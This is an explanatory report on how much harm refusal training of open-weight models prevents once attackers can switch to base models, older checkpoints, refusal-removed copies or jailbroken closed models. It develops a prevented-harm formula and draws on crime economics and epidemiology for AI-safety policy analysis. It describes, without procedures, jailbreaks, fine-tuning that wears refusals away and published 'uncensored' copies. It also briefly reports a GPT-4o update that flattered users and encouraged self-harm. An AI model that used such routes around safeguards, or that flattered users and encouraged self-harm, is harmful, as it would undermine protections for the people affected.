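# How much harm safety tuning of open-weight models prevents when attackers can use other models

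## Refusal training and the substitutes open to an attacker

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have all released such models. Before release, most developers give a model extra training, called safety tuning or refusal training, that teaches it to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. An attacker who is refused can turn to other models, some of which don't refuse any requests. How much harm the tuning prevents therefore depends on what else the attacker can use and whether they bother to use it.

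### How a model learns to refuse

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. Training adjusts them in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of data to produce a base model. A second stage, post-training, refines it for particular uses. A base language model has learned to predict how a text continues, but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions. If a user types a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since either is a plausible continuation.

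Meta documented the whole sequence for Llama 2, a family of models from July 2023, in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). It pre-trained the models on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then trained them on written requests paired with good responses. One sample request asks for a brutal, profane insult, and the response politely declines. Next, Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback. It trained a separate reward model to score responses based on people's preferences between them, then trained the chat model towards responses with high scores. Meta repeated this step several times and called the result Llama 2-Chat. Human raters then judged its answers to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers.

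This kind of post-training changes a model's behavior much more than its knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. So a model that refuses to explain something can often still explain it once the refusal is removed or bypassed.

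### Why a developer cannot take a release back

People use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, through servers that the developer controls. The developer can monitor requests, filter out harmful ones, ban an account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. A filter released with open weights is a separate program that users can easily disable.

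Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face could remove the page, and Bengio and colleagues think such removals are a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But existing copies would still work, and people can share them in other ways. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes in its 2024 report on open weights that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

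### Five substitutes

A substitute is anything an attacker can use in place of the safety-tuned model as released. There are five main kinds.

- The base model released beside the tuned one. Meta published Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat together, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A user who met a refusal from the chat version could simply download the version that had never had refusal training.
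- An older checkpoint, meaning a saved version that stays usable after newer ones appear. The timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, has the Chinese developer Zhipu releasing GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. However strict Zhipu made the August model, the June one would go on working for anyone who had a copy.
- Another developer's open model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month before GLM-5.3, so an attacker could try one after the other. Strong alternatives are not scarce: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models only about four months behind closed ones.
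- A refusal-removed copy, which is a modified version of an open-weight model that no longer declines harmful requests. Spicyboros, a variant of Llama 2, is an early example. It cost $200 to make, according to Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, who put the computing bill for training the original at $3–6 million. An attacker need not spend even the $200, since others publish such copies by the thousand.
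- A closed model that someone has tricked into complying. Users trade "jailbreaks", wordings that get past a model's refusals, and some developers also sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), which can wear the refusals away. NTIA cites a 2023 study by Zhan and colleagues on removing GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning.

The substitutes open to an attacker differ in capability and ease of use. A base model or a copy with its refusals removed has much the same knowledge as the safety-tuned model, although a base model is more awkward to use. An older checkpoint is usually weaker. A closed model may well be stronger than any open one, but its developer can monitor the attacker's use and cut off access.

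### The risk of a release and the value of its tuning

Most of the policy debate has concerned marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of misuse on this idea, and NTIA adopted the idea for its advice to the US president. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from each of closed models, other technology (including search engines), and open models already in circulation.

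How much a new open-weight model adds to what attackers can already do can depend on which models it is compared with. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks for testing cyberattacks. The new model was no great advance over Mythos 5, which had been out since June, but it was a great advance over earlier open-weight models, none of which had reached that level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats cheap, accessible capabilities, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

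Marginal risk is a property of the decision to release a model. The harm that safety tuning prevents is the expected harm if the developer released the model without the tuning, minus the expected harm if the developer releases it with the tuning. People often confuse the two and make unsound inferences, such as that a model's refusals do not matter because the model adds little risk, or that its release is dangerous because its refusals are easy to remove.

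Releasing a model can add far more harm than its safety tuning prevents, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer has a model that is much better at some kind of attack than anything available before. If the developer keeps it private, attackers cause 2 serious incidents a year. If the developer releases it untuned, they cause 10. The developer releases a tuned version alongside the base model, and attackers cause 9.8, because almost everyone who meets a refusal downloads the base model. The release has therefore added 7.8 incidents a year, while the tuning has prevented 0.2.

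Safety tuning can also prevent harm when the marginal risk of releasing the tuned model is close to zero. Suppose a new model only matches a tuned model that everyone already has, and no version of either without refusals is in circulation. Releasing the new model with tuning adds almost nothing to the risk, but releasing it untuned would have given attackers a model without refusals, which they lacked.

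### The 2023 dispute over Llama 2

The argument developed around Meta's models. In early 2023, the company offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights soon leaked. As Kapoor and colleagues recount, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to express concern about the release strategy.

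Meta released Llama 2 much more freely that July. It held back the 34-billion-parameter size because it had not had time for enough red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but it released base models in three other sizes, which had no refusal training. Within two days, users had also published "uncensored" versions of the smallest Llama 2 model, intended not to refuse requests.

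In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues ran an event at MIT at which 17 people played would-be bioterrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. Each participant questioned two models side by side, making the malicious purpose as plain as possible, and could also search the web. One model was Spicyboros, a copy with its refusals removed, which had been given some extra training on virology papers. The other was Meta's chat-tuned model with its refusals in place, which the researchers confusingly called "Base".

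The chat-tuned model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the copy with its refusals removed nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the copy much more helpful. Nobody assembled everything needed in the one to three hours available, though one participant came very close. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to obtain such weapons, however well the developers had safeguarded the models.

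The main objection was that the study had no baseline. No group of participants had used web search alone, and Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the study made no comparison with what people could learn from the internet. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against a six-step framework and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. They also cited two experiments from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack.

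Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that a model saves a non-expert the trouble of finding and understanding facts, even if those facts are available elsewhere, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". That is a reasonable reply, but the event could not test it. The event also left a gap in the evidence on the value of refusal training, which drew less attention at the time. Because the organisers gave everyone the refusal-removed copy, it remained unknown what participants would have done on their own after a refusal.

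### Two opening positions

One position is that refusal training is pointless once a single unsafe equivalent exists. Removing the refusals may take some skill, but only one person has to do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. NTIA accepts much of this when it describes removal followed by free redistribution as "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that people will go on misusing existing models to produce fake sexual images of real people, even if future models have robust safeguards. Gopal and colleagues used the argument to oppose releasing the weights of highly capable models at all, but a developer could also use it to justify releasing a model without paying for safety tuning.

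How much harm refusal training prevents depends on how closely an attacker's substitute matches the tuned model. Touvron and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no public base model was a suitable substitute for a product like ChatGPT, and they credited fine-tuning with making such products more usable as well as safer. A copy of the tuned model with its refusals removed is a much closer substitute. If every developer skips the tuning because someone else's model is already unsafe, there will always be an unsafe model to justify skipping it. NTIA warns against this reasoning for releases, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one over successive releases.

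The other position is that tuning helps because most people who misuse models use the easiest tool available. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack either the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. On this view, a refusal that can be broken still helps if it is enough of a nuisance that some people give up or use something that works less well. Casper and colleagues set a similar standard for technical defences in general. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, they argue, so the realistic aim is to make tampering onerous. The remark by Gopal and colleagues about ease also supports this side, because if ease encourages misuse, a little difficulty should discourage it.

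However, the people deterred by a small obstacle may not be the ones who would have done the most damage. Bengio and colleagues themselves single out highly motivated attackers as the remaining concern. The skill needed to remove safeguards is also little barrier if a quick search turns up a copy with them already removed. The two positions differ largely on questions of fact: how many people give up when a model refuses, how many look for something else, and how well what they find works.

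## A formula for prevented harm when attackers can switch

A short formula can combine the number of attackers whom refusals turn away, the share of them who switch, and the quality of what they switch to. It is built from standard parts, and nobody has tested how well it predicts prevented harm. It can't supply these numbers, but it helps sort the evidence by showing which number each piece helps estimate and which numbers are still missing.

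### Two releases of the same model

The harm that safety tuning prevents is the harm that would occur if a developer released a model without refusal training, minus the harm that would occur if the developer released the same model with it. Without refusal training, the model still follows instructions, so it tries to answer everything. Attackers can get the same other models in both cases.

Nobody can observe the same world both with and without safety tuning, so at least one of the two harm figures in the subtraction is always an estimate. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use comparisons of this kind for closed models in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They estimate the risk with no AI assistant, with an assistant that answers all requests, and with the same assistant behind safeguards. Because they want to know whether the assistant is safe to deploy, they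 subtract the risk with no assistant from the risk with the safeguarded one. The reduction in risk due to the safeguards is the risk with the assistant that answers all requests minus the risk with the safeguarded one.

Suppose a group of N people would use the untuned model to cause harm, and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. The group then causes N × p incidents a year on average. Risk modellers often work this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, builds its estimates from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by a success. Here p combines the number of attempts and the success rate. If some incidents do more damage than others, N × p also has to be multiplied by the damage per incident. The formula leaves out people who would use another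 tool whether or not this model was tuned, since tuning it changes nothing for them.

In the tuned world, a share d of the group, called the leaving share, meets refusals and stops using the model as released. The rest keep using it, perhaps by rewording their requests or asking only for things that look harmless. The formula assumes that they succeed as often as before, so they cause N × p × (1 − d) incidents.

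Some of the attackers who leave give up, and the rest switch to a substitute. The switching share, s, is the fraction of leavers who switch. Substitute effectiveness, e, is an attacker's chance of causing harm with the substitute divided by their chance with the untuned model. If e is 0.6, an attacker with a 1% chance using the untuned model has a 0.6% chance using the substitute. The switchers therefore cause N × p × d × s × e incidents.

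Subtracting both kinds of remaining harm from N × p leaves N × p × d × (1 − s × e). Adding up the groups gives the whole formula:

**Prevented harm = the sum over attacker groups of N × p × d × (1 − s × e)**

The part before the bracket is the harm that the people who leave would have done with the untuned model. The product s × e is the fraction of that harm that they still do using substitutes.

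Someone who downloads a copy of the model with its refusals removed counts as having switched, even though the copy is nearly the same model. Tuning prevents no harm whether an expert gets around the refusals in the released model (d = 0) or instantly switches to a perfect copy (d, s and e all equal 1).

The assumption about people who stay may slightly understate how much harm tuning prevents, because rewording takes time and a partly unhelpful model may make them fail more often. But the formula also leaves out the downsides of refusals for everyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, includes them. It compares releasing the same model openly with and without default safeguards that skilled users can remove. The safeguards are worth having if the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the friction they cause for defenders and any other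 benefits lost, after allowing for differences in irreversible harm. The paper represents deterrence as a single share, which combines everything in d × (1 − s × e). A low share could mean that few people leave or that nearly everyone who leaves finds something just as good, and a developer would respond to those problems differently.

### An invented example

As an example with made-up figures, suppose 1,000 people would misuse a new model if it answered them. Most are casual users with little chance of doing damage. A smaller number are skilled, and 20 are experts who can get what they need from the tuned model without triggering a refusal.

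| Group | N | p | d | s | e | Incidents a year without tuning | Prevented if nobody switches | Prevented after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 800 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 7.2 | 5.04 |
| Skilled users | 180 | 5% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 3.6 | 1.01 |
| Experts | 20 | 20% | 0 | – | – | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | | 21 | 10.8 | 6.05 |

Refusals turn away 720 of the 800 casual users, and those 720 would have caused 7.2 incidents. Half of them give up. The other 360 find a substitute that works 60% as well and cause 2.16 incidents with it, so tuning prevents 5.04 incidents in this group. Only 72 of the 180 skilled users leave, and about 65 of those switch to something 80% as good. The 72 would have caused 3.6 incidents, and those who switch still cause 2.59, so tuning prevents 1.01 in this group.

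Tuning appears to prevent 10.8 of the 21 incidents, or 51%, if we ignore switching. It actually prevents about 6.05, or 29%, because attackers still carry out the other 4.75 with other models. A developer that could count all misuse of its own released model, but not misuse of other models, would credit the tuning with the full 10.8.

The switching share, s, is probably the hardest of these inputs to observe, because people who leave one model don't report which one they use next. Tuning would prevent 10.8 incidents if nobody switched. It would still prevent 3.6 if everyone who left switched, because the substitutes in this example are worse than the model. So even if s is unknown, knowing the other inputs would show that tuning prevents between 17% and 51% of the harm, a wide range that excludes zero.

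### Changing the inputs

If a perfect copy exists and everyone who wants it finds it, s and e both equal 1 and tuning prevents nothing. People who call refusal training pointless have this case in mind, but it requires both conditions. If the copy is perfect but only half of the people who leave ever use it, tuning still prevents 5.4 of the 21 incidents.

Tuning prevents much more harm when the new model is far ahead of its substitutes. Suppose the new model triples everyone's chance of success, to 3%, 15% and 60%, while the substitutes stay as useful as before. Then e falls to a third of its earlier value, because it measures the substitute against the new model. Without tuning there would be 63 incidents a year, and tuning prevents about 27.6 of them.

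That large figure holds only while the substitutes are other, weaker models. Suppose someone publishes a copy of the new model that works just as well but has its refusals removed, and 95% of the attackers who leave the tuned model switch to that copy. Tuning then prevents only about 1.6 incidents, and the other 61 or so still happen. For the most capable open-weight model available at a given time, the harm that tuning prevents depends almost entirely on how easily attackers can find and run modified copies of that model.

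*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to reason about a distribution of possible modified versions of a model. For the formula, that means estimating s and e for the versions attackers are likely to obtain. A version damaged by poor modification hardly matters if attackers can find a well-made one just as easily.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) explains that OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only limited new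 harm. If attackers could get the rival models to comply, e for this kind of biological help may have been close to 1. But test scores don't measure the chance of causing harm, so controlled tests of the capability gap between models give only part of what is needed to estimate e.

Tuning increases harm if s × e is greater than 1. Since s can't be more than 1, this can only happen if the substitute is more dangerous than the untuned model. If e for the skilled users in the original example were 1.5 instead of 0.8, tuning would add 1.26 incidents a year in that group. Something like this may have happened with the painkiller OxyContin, which its maker reformulated in 2010 to make it harder to abuse. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2017) attributes a substantial share of the later rise in heroin deaths to the change. It found less evidence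 that opioid deaths fell overall, possibly because people moved to other opioids, including more dangerous ones such as fentanyl.

### How an attacker chooses

The values of d and s result from many people's decisions. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), the usual starting point for analysing such decisions, treats offending as an economic choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs rather than in having some special motivation.

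With AI models, an attacker compares several options: the tuned model, each substitute, working without AI, and giving up. The value of each option is the chance of success times the gain, minus the money, skill and time it takes and the risk of detection. Skill counts because an attacker who lacks it must spend time learning or pay someone who has it. The risk of detection varies a good deal between substitutes. Clymer and colleagues describe a set of safeguards for a closed model in which the developer bans repeat offenders and reports the worst cases to the authorities. There may be nobody monitoring an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, so a weaker open model can be a better choice than a stronger closed one.

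In another example with invented numbers, a fraudster would make $2,000 from a successful scam and could earn $60 by spending the same hours on something else.

- With the untuned model, the scam has a 10% chance of success, worth $200 on average. It takes $50 worth of effort, so the net value is $150.
- With the tuned model, rewording requests until they work adds $70 of effort. The net value is $80.
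- With a substitute, the chance of success is 8%, worth $160. The effort is $50, plus $60 to find the substitute and set it up, for a net value of $50.

The fraudster stays with the tuned model and rewords the requests. If better training raises the cost of rewording from $70 to $130, that option is worth $20. Both it and the substitute are then worth less than $60, so the fraudster gives up. Then somebody posts a ready-to-run copy that is no more capable than the old substitute but costs $20 to set up. Its net value is $90, so the fraudster switches to it. The substitute's effectiveness stayed at 0.8, but because getting it became $40 cheaper, the training moved this person's scam to another model instead of preventing it.

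Now suppose the scam pays $20,000. Every option is then worth well over $1,000, so no plausible amount of rewording or setup will deter the fraudster. A fixed obstacle deters people whose expected gain is only just worth the trouble, so in this model d should fall as the stakes rise. We need the evidence on friction to tell whether real attackers respond to obstacles this small.

Clymer and colleagues measure a similar choice in time. They define a misuse attempt as a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how long such people would be willing to persist, and testers measure how long it takes to get each harmful request past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day. That takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker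 needs 50 days for the same chance of success. Someone willing to spend only 30 days gets about 60 answers and probably fails.

An attacker using a closed model with active monitoring may have to keep spending time on evasion as the requests mount up. With an open-weight model, the attacker needs to find and set up a refusal-removed copy only once. If that takes half a day, the attacker has all 100 answers in 20 and a half days instead of 20. The obstacle may still put off someone who wanted a single answer, but it adds almost no time to a long project.

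Research on cybercrime gives some reason to think that attackers do not take every opening. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users come to no harm each year, despite their many weaknesses, because large-scale attacks must be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams add that if building a tool to exploit a software flaw takes a lot of work up front, mass attackers should be slow to build new tools, prefer simple flaws and exploit only one flaw per software version. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

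By analogy, a criminal with a working set-up may keep it for months after a better model appears, so s can be well below 1 even when good substitutes exist. But once someone publishes a copy of a model with its refusals removed, everyone else can skip much of the initial work.

Whether attackers switch depends on how similar the other model is, as well as on the effort and expense of switching. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, developed the idea of "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits that make an offender see one offence as a plausible replacement for another. A copy of the same model that runs in the same software shares nearly all of these properties with the original. A base model that needs careful prompting before it will answer shares fewer. Attackers who switch may also end up with a model that works less well. Security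 screens in London post offices similarly pushed robbers towards methods that Hesseling, in *Displacement*, describes as more likely to fail.

Under the choice model, a well-informed attacker would already be using any substitute that was more dangerous than the untuned model and just as cheap and easy to use. So e above 1 makes sense only if the more dangerous substitute is more expensive or harder to use, or if the attacker found it by searching after a refusal. The second explanation is plausible, because a teenager who asks a small model for something nasty is unlikely to have compared other models first. The assumption that attackers weigh gains against expense and effort probably fits organised fraud better than misuse driven by curiosity or spite.

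### Why one average attacker won't do

Applying the formula to averages instead of to each group separately can overstate the prevented harm. In the original example, the average chance of causing harm is 2.1%. Of the 1,000 people, 792 leave, so the average d is about 0.79. About 54% of those who leave switch, and their substitutes are on average 63% as effective as the untuned model. Putting these figures into the formula gives 11.0 prevented incidents, nearly twice the correct figure of 6.05.

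The error arises because most of the people who leave would have done little harm. Casual users make up 80% of the group and 91% of those who leave, but they would account for only 38% of the harm without tuning. An average over people therefore gives their behavior far too much weight. The same problem can arise within a subgroup if its more determined members are both more dangerous and less likely to leave. Splitting the subgroup again corrects it.

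So far every incident has counted the same. Suppose instead that, compared with a casual user's incident, a skilled user's does five times the damage and an expert's does a hundred times. The total harm without tuning is then 453 units, of which the 20 experts account for 400. Tuning prevents about 10 units, or 2%, down from 29% when incidents counted equally, even though users respond to refusals as before.

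This is why it matters who the attackers are. Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone assessing misuse to name the likely attackers and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state-sponsored team will work differently. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommend assessing risk separately for each threat profile, taking account of the number of malicious actors and their motives, capacity and existing tools. They note that a criminal group and a state might use the same ability to find software flaws in different ways.

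A survey showing that 90% of users give up after a refusal would therefore be of little use by itself for estimating prevented harm. It might be nearly enough for fraud or harassment, where many people each do a moderate amount of damage. But the harm prevented from biological weapons could depend almost entirely on a few people whom no survey would reach.

### What delay is worth

The 6.05 incidents are a yearly rate that holds only while the inputs stay the same. As copies spread and rival models improve, s and e rise and the rate falls. Tuning can lose its value even if nobody removes the refusals, because a later model without refusals may be just as good. The total benefit is the harm avoided each month, summed until attackers have an equal substitute.

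At 6.05 incidents a year, tuning prevents about half an incident a month. Over six months, that comes to about three incidents if the rate holds throughout and then drops to zero, or about one and a half if it declines steadily to zero. For the model that was far ahead of its substitutes, tuning prevented 27.6 incidents a year, or 2.3 a month. Over a four-month lead, it would prevent about nine incidents at the full rate, or between four and five with a steady decline. Four months of delay for a very capable model can therefore prevent more incidents than a year of delay for an ordinary one.

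Attackers may not have to wait for other developers' models to catch up, because copies of the same model with refusals removed can appear as quickly as they did for Llama 2. If every attacker who left had switched to an equally good copy after two days, tuning even the far-ahead model would have prevented only about 0.15 incidents.

In practice the effect would end more gradually, because people take time to hear about a copy and serious attacks take time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a method that defeated all the safeguards on a closed model. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit. They propose that the developer use that time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either for copies that people already have, so any time gained mainly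 helps potential victims and those who protect them.

Whether a delay prevents harm or only postpones it depends on the kind of harm. Fraud is ongoing, so four months with less of it means fewer people lose money, even if the rate later returns to what it would have been. But if someone planning a single attack waits four months for a suitable model and then goes ahead, the delay only postpones the damage. It prevents the attack only if the attacker loses interest, someone catches them, or defenders make the attack harder in the meantime.

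That last effect could be larger than the direct one. Suppose that, during a four-month lead, software companies fix enough flaws to reduce the skilled users' chance of success with the far-ahead model from 15% to 12%. Even after everyone has equal substitutes, there would be 5.4 fewer incidents a year for as long as the improvement lasted. Only the fixes that would otherwise have come too late count as a benefit of tuning. The delay will also be worth less if the model refuses to help security staff find flaws in their own software, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* allows for in its cost of friction.

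## What attributable-risk methods can and cannot supply

Epidemiologists use attributable-risk methods to estimate how many cases of a disease would be prevented if one of its causes were removed. The same calculation works for AI misuse, with successful attacks as the cases and access to a model as the cause. Attackers' success rates can then be used to estimate the share of harm attributable to that access. The standard calculation, though, assumes that nothing replaces the removed cause, whereas an attacker who loses access to one model can look for another.

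### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without exposure to a suspected cause. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) defines it as (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected if nobody had been exposed. The paper's example is an early estimate by Richard Doll for England and Wales, with 11,189 lung cancer deaths observed and 1,875 expected without smoking. On those figures, smoking accounted for 83% of the deaths.

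Nobody can observe E, so researchers estimate it from how much the exposure raises a person's risk. Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure*, credits the usual formula to a 1953 paper on lung cancer by Levin:

**Attributable fraction = P(RR − 1) / (1 + P(RR − 1))**

P is the share of the population that is exposed. RR, the relative risk, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

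In a hypothetical year, 500 people each attempt an attack. Of these, 200 (40%) use a certain untuned model, which triples their chance of success from 10% to 30%. The proportion using the model, P, is 0.4 and the relative risk, RR, is 3, so P(RR − 1) is 0.8 and the attributable fraction is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Counting incidents gives the same answer. The 300 people without the model cause 30 incidents and the 200 with it cause 60. At the 10% success rate, those 200 would have caused only 20, so 40 of the 90 incidents, or 44%, are attributable to the model.

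Miettinen also gives an equivalent formula, which multiplies the exposed share of cases by (RR − 1)/RR. Here 60 of the 90 incidents involved the model, and (RR − 1)/RR is also two-thirds, so the result is again 44%. This version suits AI misuse better, because investigators can sometimes learn which model an attacker used, while most people who try and fail never appear in any record. The exposed share also sets an upper limit without an estimate of RR. If only 5% of incidents involve a model, removing it can't directly prevent more than 5% of them.

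### What attackers would use instead

The 44% figure assumes that the 200 attackers would continue without any model. If they could use a substitute that multiplies their success by 2.5, they would cause 50 incidents instead of 20.

The potential impact fraction accounts for substitution by comparing current exposure with whatever would replace it. If unexposed attackers have a relative risk of 1 and the 40% who are exposed have a relative risk of 3, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the substitute carries a relative risk of 2.5, the average falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. Only 11% of the harm (0.2 / 1.8) is therefore avoidable, or 10 incidents out of 90. Mansournia and Altman call this measure the generalised impact fraction and recommend it because completely removing an exposure is often unrealistic. Many people, for example, keep smoking despite legal restrictions and programmes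 to help them quit.

The same 200 attackers could respond to refusals in other ways, and the answer changes each time.

| What the 200 users of the model do | Incidents they cause | All incidents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on using it untuned | 60 | 90 | – |
| Attack without any model | 20 | 50 | 44% |
| All switch to the substitute | 50 | 80 | 11% |
| Half get round the refusals, half switch | 55 | 85 | 6% |
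| Half give up attacking, half switch | 25 | 55 | 39% |
| All give up attacking | 0 | 30 | 67% |

Refusals could prevent a larger share of harm than the attributable fraction, because that fraction rests on the assumption that people who lose access to the model keep attacking, and some may stop.

The potential impact fraction is the prevented-harm formula expressed as a share of all incidents. If every attacker switches and substitute effectiveness is 2.5/3, or about 0.83, the 60 incidents fall by about 17%, or 10. Epidemiological methods therefore still require knowing how many attackers switch and how well their substitutes work.

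When the developer has already tuned the model, researchers observe only the 80 incidents that still happened and have to infer the 10 that tuning prevented. For protective factors, Miettinen defines a prevented fraction, which divides the prevented cases by all the cases that would have occurred without protection. Here that is 10/90, or 11%. Dividing by the 80 observed incidents would wrongly give 12.5%. The larger problem is that researchers can't tell from the 80 incidents alone whether tuning prevented 10 others or none.

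### Incidents in which the attacker used the model

Even if logs show that an attacker used a model, safety tuning might not have stopped the attack. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) explains why by distinguishing excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped cause, even if the exposure only made it happen sooner. Every excess case is etiologic, but many etiologic cases may not be excess cases.

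In one example, a group of former military personnel was exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, compared with 18 expected without the radiation, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have made every case appear five years early, which moved six cases into the 20-year period. It would then have contributed to 100% of the cases. Or it may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, in which case it contributed to only 25%. The data fit both accounts equally well, and only knowledge of the biology, rather than a larger study, could settle which is right.

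Greenland and Robins also describe a soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The gunfire certainly caused his death, but he might have lived only ten seconds longer if it had missed.

A model can be in the same position as that machine gun. In the invented case, the model may have helped in all 60 incidents in which attackers used it, or 67% of the total, but 50 of those 60 would have happened without it because attackers could have used the substitute.

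Epidemiologists with a good comparison group can estimate the excess fraction, even though they can't see the causal mechanism inside each patient. Investigators of AI misuse can see the model's part in an attack fairly clearly when a chat log shows exactly what the attacker asked for and how they used the answer. But they lack a comparison group of people with the same aims whose requests were refused.

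The right fraction to use depends on the purpose. Greenland and Robins discuss legislation that would award full compensation only if an exposure was more likely than not to have induced the plaintiff's disease. They argue that using the excess fraction for this is biased against plaintiffs, because a person who falls ill years early has still been harmed. A developer deciding whether to pay for safety tuning needs to know how many fewer attacks there would be, so the excess fraction is the right one for that decision.

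The excess fraction also depends on where the counting period ends. An annual count shows no benefit if tuning delays an attack from March to June, but it shows one attack prevented if tuning delays an attack from December to January. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for example in years of life lost.

### Several developers with equivalent models

The soldier's death would have had a second sufficient cause if the shell was also going to kill him. Philosophers and lawyers call such outcomes overdetermined, although some reserve the word for causes that take effect at the same moment. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, group these variants as redundant causation. Causation is redundant in this sense when an attacker gets the same working answer from three models, and also when the attacker uses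 the first model but would have tried the others after a refusal.

Now suppose three developers are about to release equivalent models. If any of the three is untuned, attackers will find it and cause 30 incidents. Tuning only one or two of the models prevents none of these incidents, but tuning all three prevents all 30.

Measuring each developer's effect separately gives odd totals. If none of the three developers tunes its model, tuning by any one of them would have prevented nothing, so their effects add up to zero. If all three tune, 30 incidents would have followed if any one of them alone had not, so their effects add up to 90. Greenland and Robins describe the same problem with lung cancer among people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, where the two attributable fractions add up to more than one. They call dividing such cases between the responsible parties "a legal rather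 than a scientific problem".

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one rule for dividing credit for the prevented incidents among developers. Each developer's credit is the average number of prevented incidents its tuning adds, across every possible order of tuning. Three developers can tune in six orders. In each, the first two to tune add nothing and the last adds 30. Each developer is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a credit of 2 × 30/6 = 10, and the credits add up to the 30 incidents actually prevented.

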